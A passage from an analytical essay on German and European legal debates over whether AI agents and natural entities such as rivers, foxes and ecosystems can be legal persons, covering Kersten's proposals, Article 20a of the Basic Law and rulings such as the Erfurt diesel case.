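The law could also reach Teubner's result without his theory. Rossipaul mentions a proposal by the lawyer Stefan Klingbeil to treat a machine's actions, by legal fiction, as the conduct of the contracting party. A statute could make businesses liable for software as they are for employees. The bakery would get its €20,000, and the agent would legally remain a thing. So Teubner makes a good case for the liability, but Auer is right that it does not require a new legal subject.

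Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* ("Addresses of Communication as Digital Legal Subjects"), defends Teubner on sociological grounds. For Bora, a person is a point to which people attribute messages, and it need not be a human being. Words such as "I" refer to different things depending on who is speaking. If software takes its turn in a conversation and its "I" refers to the software, it already functions as an address. This may describe how people deal with chatbots, but it does not show that the law should do the same. Auer had pointed out that if every working system of communication needed rights, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would need them too. She would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats.

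Wesche also prefers nature, for a different reason. In the interview with Kersten and Wesche, he accepts that digital technology and nature both develop dynamics of their own, independent of human action. But he says that even the most advanced self-driving car is an artefact, whereas nature has grown. Kersten did not take up the question about machines in that interview, but his general theory implies that being an artefact cannot disqualify a candidate for legal subjectivity, since companies and foundations are artefacts too.

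Wesche's distinction makes more sense within his own theory, which bases nature's rights on the value that nature creates. The makers and owners of a machine can already claim the value it produces, while nobody made the river. This is a reason to treat the two differently under a theory of property, but it does little to settle who should pay for spoiled flour.

### Basic rights for machines

Kersten differs from most supporters of a digital status on basic rights. Rossipaul names him as the main exception among German lawyers, who have mostly ignored or rejected the idea that AI could hold such rights. Teubner rejects it because software still mainly serves others, and Gruber because software is not sufficiently like a human being. Kersten considers it because AI increasingly performs functions in areas that basic rights protect, such as communication. In 2019 he wrote a separate essay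 on AI and art.

Rossipaul develops this idea using Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, which extends suitable basic rights to juristic persons. She does not think a lack of human members excludes AI from this protection, and concludes that a social bot, a program that posts on social media, can have its own right to freedom of expression. A state ban on the bot's posts would therefore interfere with the bot's right as well as its user's.

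This is much harder to justify than a rule about flour. A bot's users can usually invoke their own freedom of expression, and readers have an interest in reading what it produces. A separate right for the bot makes a difference mainly where no human wants to defend the post. It could also make it harder for a legislature to act against thousands of bots that pretend to be voters. Rossipaul's argument is consistent with Kersten's theory, but this shows only that lawmakers could grant the right. They would still need a purpose for it, and protecting human debate could be a reason either to grant it or to refuse it.

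### European law in late 2026

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long term. Under this status, the most advanced autonomous robots might become electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 Parliament stated, in a resolution on liability for AI, that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

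German lawyers continue to debate the idea. In *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Legal Subjectivity for Artificial Intelligence"), Hawighorst (2026) draws on legal doctrine and philosophy to examine the conditions under which AI systems might qualify as electronic persons. European legislators have meanwhile concentrated on the people and companies behind the machines. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

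The EU did revise its product liability rules. The new directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. An injured person will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective AI system without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

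This will help a pedestrian knocked down by a defective delivery robot but not the bakery, because the directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover purely financial losses. The bakery would still have to rely on its contract with the purchasing service, and its claim would depend on whether a German court would treat a program's mistake like an employee's.

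## Animals, plants and ecosystems as legal persons

Kersten's proposals for nature are more detailed than those for machines. He names the clause of the Basic Law that parliament should amend, the animals and plants that could become legal persons, and the people who could sue for them.

### Five legal framings of nature

In his 2017 essay on rights of nature, Kersten distinguishes five ways the law can treat nature. They differ mainly in who can go to court. To compare them, suppose a factory poisons a river and kills the fish.

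In the traditional view, nature has no legal status and benefits only when people enforce their own rights. For example, if someone poisons a river and the poison reaches a farmer's well, the farmer can sue for damage to health or property, which also benefits the river. But no one can sue if the poison kills only fish that belong to nobody.

Another concept in international law is the common heritage of humanity, under which international institutions look after certain areas. The deep seabed is the standard example. Kersten points out that the concept covers only a few charismatic parts of nature and does not protect them from exploitation. In the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, states chose the even weaker phrase "common concern" because they feared that a strong status for nature would stop them from using their own resources.

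A constitution can also make environmental protection a state objective, as Article 20a of the Basic Law does. The state must then protect the river, but neither the farmer nor the river can sue the state for failing to do so.

Article 42 of the 1993 Russian constitution goes further and gives everyone a human right to a favourable environment, to reliable information about its condition, and to compensation if violations of environmental law harm their health or property. People living near the river could therefore object before the poison reached anyone's well. Kersten considers this innovative but adds that Russia's severe environmental problems are a hard test of it.

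Ecuador's 2008 constitution makes nature a legal person. Under Article 71, nature, or Pachamama (an Andean name for Mother Earth), has a right to respect for its existence and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles. Any person or community can call on the authorities to enforce this right, even if they have not suffered any harm. In 2025 Ecuador was still the only country with such rights in its constitution, according to García Ruales and Gutmann in politische ökologie's *Rechte der Natur* (2025).

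Kersten finds Ecuador's approach the most inspiring, but he would combine it with human rights. In his 2022 essay in Blätter, he also wants the Basic Law to give people rights to ecological integrity and environmental information. The factory could then face claims from both its neighbours and the river.

### Article 20a and its "fear clause"

Under Article 20a, "the state shall protect the natural foundations of life and animals". Kersten mainly objects that the state alone decides whether, when and how to protect nature, and that citizens cannot enforce the duty. He calls this constitutional law "from above".

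He also objects to the second half of the sentence, under which the legislature, the executive and the courts protect nature "all within the framework of the constitutional order". Those limits already apply to everything the state does. In the interview with Kersten and Wesche, Kersten concludes that the drafters spelled them out because they feared nature might become too active in the legal order, and he calls this passage the "fear clause" (*Angstklausel*). It is good evidence of the drafters' caution but weaker evidence of the article's effect. If the words only repeat what already applies, deleting them would change little.

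Article 20a refers to future generations and so adopts the principle of sustainability, which lawyers usually understand as a balance between social, economic and ecological interests. Kersten thinks it is too late for such a balance because species are dying out so fast and Germany has to store nuclear waste for a million years.

Kersten exaggerates when he says that Article 20a has played no constitutional role in thirty years. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down rules on keeping laying hens, in a case brought by the state government of Rhineland-Palatinate. In 2021 the court partly upheld complaints by mostly young people against the Climate Protection Act, because the Act left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. The court derived a right to have one's future freedom protected from Article 20a combined with the general freedom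 of action, and parliament soon tightened the Act.

Both decisions still fit Kersten's diagnosis, because in each case someone with access to the court prompted legal change. But the successful complainants in 2021 were humans, and they won without any rights of nature.

### Ecological persons in Article 19(3)

As Bosselmann and Lomfeld explain in politische ökologie, Kersten's plan to add ecological persons to Article 19(3) of the Basic Law would need two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. They list six places where parliament could put rights of nature, from Article 20a to a new "dignity" of nature in Article 1. Others would copy Ecuador's provisions into a new Article 20b, but Kersten told LMU in 2022 that he prefers more nuanced wording. Under his proposed change to Article 19(3), a fox could have freedom of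 movement without freedom of the press.

The legislature would then have to decide which ecological persons exist, who represents them and how they can sue. Kersten suggests recognising animals individually. In 2022 he proposed the same for endangered plants, but in 2023 he spoke to LMU of iconic or emblematic ones. This change makes a plant's status depend more on what people admire. It would exclude a rare moss that nobody notices and include a famous old oak of a common species.

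The law would protect all other plants as part of an ecosystem, such as a river or a landscape, that is itself a legal person. People could still mow the grass and pick daisies, but poisoning the meadow would violate its rights. Kersten would also let the legislature recognise air, water and the climate as legal persons.

Kersten offers several models of representation. The legislature could appoint an individual advocate for a wild animal or a redwood and an association for a more complex system. It could also let anyone sue, as in Ecuador.

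Besides the river's duties under water law and the animals' taxes, Kersten mentions that barbastelle bats could be responsible for keeping their ecosystem working and could sue for an injunction if human intervention endangered it. This responsibility is more a power to sue than a duty, since nobody could sensibly blame the bats for failing. Property raises a harder question, because if a river owned a park and a bank account, villagers whose houses it had flooded might want to claim the money. Kersten would leave the management of such property to a new ecological code.

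With these rules, Kersten wants to create equality of arms between nature and companies. A mining company can already invoke its basic rights to property and commercial freedom when an authority refuses it a permit, but nature has no basic right to invoke against a permit the authority grants.

Basic rights are supposed to bind parliament, but under Kersten's proposal parliament would decide who holds them. A legislature that disliked the idea could recognise only a few famous oaks. Kersten also wants to create a parliamentary commissioner for nature and let the environment minister object to government decisions, partly because he fears that ecological rights would otherwise have no effect because the legislature has such wide discretion.

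### A fox and a river in court

If an authority allowed hunters to kill foxes in a meadow where ground-nesting lapwings raise their chicks, the fox's advocate could challenge the permit by invoking the fox's right to life. The court would apply the usual test for interference with a basic right, asking whether the killing served a legitimate aim, whether it would work, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm was proportionate. The fox should win if an electric fence would protect the nests, but would probably lose if foxes kept getting through.

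Hunters in Germany kill several hundred thousand foxes a year, and each fox would be a separate legal person. Courts could not examine every case, so the legislature would have to regulate hunting through general rules, and advocates would mostly challenge those rules.

A river would have a right to its own integrity. Kersten also mentions the inviolability of the home, which he treats sometimes as a right of the ecosystem and sometimes as a right of the animals in it. This right suits the animals better, because a river has no home. For large rivers such as the Elbe or the Rhine, he suggests that anyone in the world could sue over poison, construction projects or plans to straighten the channel. Since basic rights bind the state, someone suing over poison from a factory would normally challenge the factory's permit. To sue the factory itself, the river would need a claim under ordinary law,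 like the one a landowner has when someone pollutes their soil.

Kersten accepts that a river with rights could also lose in court. If a town planned a dyke that would protect its houses but cut the river off from its floodplain, the court might make the town build the dyke further back, or let the plan go ahead if no other site would keep people safe. He wants nature to have a fairer chance in court, and he expects judges to balance its rights against social and economic interests.

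In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest on the basis of nature's rights. But Dirk Hanschel, a legal scholar studying the ruling, told the science news service idw that there was reason to doubt whether such rights could prevail against powerful actors with claims to natural resources.

### From Stone to the Erfurt rulings

The American law professor Christopher Stone started the modern debate in 1972 with the article *Should Trees Have Standing?* He observed that lawmakers had repeatedly given rights to those once thought incapable of having them, such as children, women and corporations. He argued that a thing has legal rights of its own only if someone can sue in its name, the court considers the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy benefits it. For example, a guardian could sue on behalf of a polluted river, and the damages would pay for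 cleaning it.

German courts were unreceptive to suits brought for animals. In 1988 environmental groups sued in the name of the seals of the North Sea to stop waste disposal there, and the Hamburg Administrative Court held that seals could not be parties to a case. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that PETA had filed on behalf of piglets against castration without anaesthetic.

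In August 2024 the Erfurt Regional Court became the first German court to accept rights of nature. It awarded €6,670 to the buyer of a diesel car with illegal software that reduced emissions only during tests, as EEB's *Crime and… promise?* (2026) recounts. The judge, Martin Borowsky, held that nature, or a single ecosystem such as a river or forest, is an "ecological person" with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He combined the rights to life and integrity with the Charter's article on environmental protection. He also relied on the Charter's wording, since many language versions use "everyone" or "every person" rather than "human being". According to the passage of the judgment that Netzwerk Rechte der Natur (2024) quotes, these rights strengthen existing protection, and courts must consider them even if neither party mentions them.

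Talmon (2024), in *German Judge Invents Nature as an 'Ecological Person' With Own Rights*, calls this an attempt at judicial law-making. Kersten had used the term "ecological person" two years earlier, so Borowsky did not invent it, but the criticism of his method is persuasive. The Charter's article on the environment obliges the EU to include environmental protection in its policies and, like Article 20a, gives nobody a subjective right. Two supporters, Bosselmann and Lomfeld, consider it constitutionally questionable for ordinary courts to create rights of nature, though they would let judges use the idea to interpret existing rules.

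The ruling also did little for nature. By Stone's criteria, it was hardly a case about nature's own rights, because nobody sued in nature's name and the money went to the car buyer. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Erfurt (Germany) Regional Court Case* describes the rights as an additional justification for a result that existing law already supported, and notes that the decision does not bind other courts. Verfassungsblog's *Irritierend distanzlos* (2024) reports that the court gave fuller reasons in a second judgment in October 2024, after scholars criticised the brief reasons in the first. In the continuing debate on that blog, Andreas Gutmann defended the judgment.

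No higher court is known to have adopted or rejected Borowsky's reasoning. In another diesel case, the Erfurt court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether nature's rights affect how far a court may reduce a buyer's damages. The Court of Justice has since confirmed in a different case that such buyers can claim compensation, but it based its ruling on EU rules about vehicle approval.

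In 2022 Spain's parliament made the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon, a legal person, taking the legislative route that Kersten recommends. The party Vox challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *In ruhige Gewässer* (2024). Ax, Cray and Gerhartsreiter report in *Katalysatoren für die Transformation* (2025) that, in the court's view, the legislature may decide who or what is a legal person. That view closely matches Kersten's theory, although a Spanish ruling does not settle what Germany's Basic Law permits.

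### Who decides what nature wants

Klaus Bosselmann, a German environmental lawyer, called for rights of nature in the mid-1980s. He proposed that the Basic Law should limit personal freedom by "the rights of the natural environment" as well as the rights of others. In *Vom Regen in die Traufe* ("Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire"), Keller (1986) replied that humans would still define what nature is and wants. She asked how Bosselmann would separate the rights of centipedes, tigers and roses, and whether the nature he wanted to protect included earthquakes and epidemics.

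Ax and colleagues answer that companies need representatives too, and that procedural law can determine who speaks for a forest. This addresses the forest's lack of a voice, but not Keller's question about what its representative should say. For a fox, the answer is fairly easy, because an advocate can assume that it is better off alive and uninjured. For a river, the legislature could set a measurable standard, such as the oxygen content of the water or the return of certain fish. Humans would still choose the standard, but a court could at least check whether the river met it.

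Gutmann takes Keller's point further in *Hybride Rechtssubjektivität* ("Hybrid Legal Subjectivity", 2021), a study of Ecuador's constitution. According to Mührel's review, *Andreas Gutmann, Hybride Rechtssubjektivität* (2021), Gutmann assumes that representatives first construct the interests they claim to defend, so the party that appears in court is a hybrid of human and nature. He also warns that representatives can abuse their position and may depend on money. Instead of rejecting rights for nature, he wants many representatives with different kinds of knowledge, including Indigenous knowledge, so that no one has a monopoly on speaking for it.

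Mührel objects that anyone could then construct and represent their own version of nature. The objection has some force, but ecological facts limit what an advocate can plausibly say. One advocate may want a river restored to its condition in 1800 and another may want to protect the birds that live on its reservoir, but neither can credibly claim that mercury is good for the fish. Gutmann's proposal would help most where the facts leave several options open, although a judge would still have to choose between them.

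### Property without interests

Wesche avoids the problem of nature's interests by denying that nature has any. He bases nature's rights on a principle that defenders of private property already accept, namely that whoever helps create value deserves a share of it. Nature pollinates crops, filters water and forms soil, so by the same principle it owns its resources. People who use these resources are using someone else's property and must not destroy it.

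Wesche's model is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which under a 2017 law is a legal person and in effect owns itself. He told the University of Oldenburg that the law should treat a building differently from the soil beneath it. The landowner could still have a private claim to the soil but would share it with nature, and so could not do whatever they liked with it.

Wesche's theory gives a guardian a clearer task than Kersten's, since preserving property is easier to define than promoting a river's interests. But many people think creating value justifies ownership because ownership rewards effort or supports freedom, and a river makes no effort and has no plans. Wesche's argument also protects nature most securely where it is useful. A remote cave with a rare beetle may contribute almost nothing that people value, though Kersten could still recognise the cave as an ecosystem.

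Another way Kersten deals with property is to exclude natural goods from ownership altogether, which parliament can do because the Basic Law lets it define what people can own. German water law already does this for groundwater and the water in flowing rivers, so nobody owns the water in the Rhine, whereas Wesche would say that the river owns it.

### When ecological persons conflict

The fox and the lapwings would both be ecological persons, so protecting one could mean killing the other. Such conflicts will become more common as the legislature recognises more of nature. The philosopher Matthias Kramm pointed out to the University of Kassel that people could use rights of nature to challenge wind or solar farms in court. If the climate were a legal person as well, as Kersten suggests, its representative might support a wind farm that the bats' representative wanted to stop.

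Courts balance human rights when they conflict, but people can agree to compromises and share certain basic needs, while a fox has to eat other animals to live. No court could protect every animal's life equally. Bosselmann conceded something similar when he wrote that a general right to life would be the end of humans who eat meat and plants. In practice, the right would have to protect animals against unjustified human interference without binding predators. The lapwings could not sue the fox, but their advocate could ask the authority to protect them from it. The authority would then have to decide how much a common animal's life counts against a rare bird's survival, a question Kersten's proposal leaves to legislators and judges.

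### Whether association suits would be enough

Recognised environmental associations in Germany can already challenge many permits without showing that their own rights have been violated. In a companion reply to Bosselmann, Uebersohn argued that such suits make rights of nature superfluous, because the law can treat a healthy river as a matter of general interest and let associations defend it. He added that judges weigh arguments rather than count them, so an extra right on nature's side need not change the result.

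Bosselmann already argued in *Eigene Rechte für die Natur?* (1986) that association suits lack a clear basis. An association that sues over a forest acts as a kind of trustee, and a trustee exercises rights for someone else. If only humans hold those rights, the association can protect the forest only as far as humans need it. If the forest had its own rights, the association would have a clear mandate. This is a good explanation of what associations do, but a legislature could give them the same mandate by statute, by allowing them to defend nature for its own sake.

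Kersten objects on more practical grounds, telling LMU that associations do not sue often enough to deal with all environmental problems. That is mainly an argument for giving them more money or letting more people sue. Ax and colleagues claim that rights of nature would also reverse the burden of proof, but a legislature would have to provide for this separately and could do the same for association suits.

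Rights for nature would make a clearer difference if they had constitutional rank. An association can usually ask a court to enforce an environmental statute, but it cannot challenge the statute for violating nature's basic rights, because nature has none. In the climate case of 2021, two environmental associations tried to appear before the Federal Constitutional Court as "advocates of nature". The court rejected their complaints because the Basic Law does not provide for such a role.

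Parliament could create that role without making rivers legal persons, by letting associations bring constitutional complaints over breaches of Article 20a. Such an amendment would need the same two-thirds majorities as Kersten's. The associations would still have to overcome the wide discretion Article 20a leaves to the state, whereas under Kersten's proposal the state would have to justify each interference with a river's basic right.
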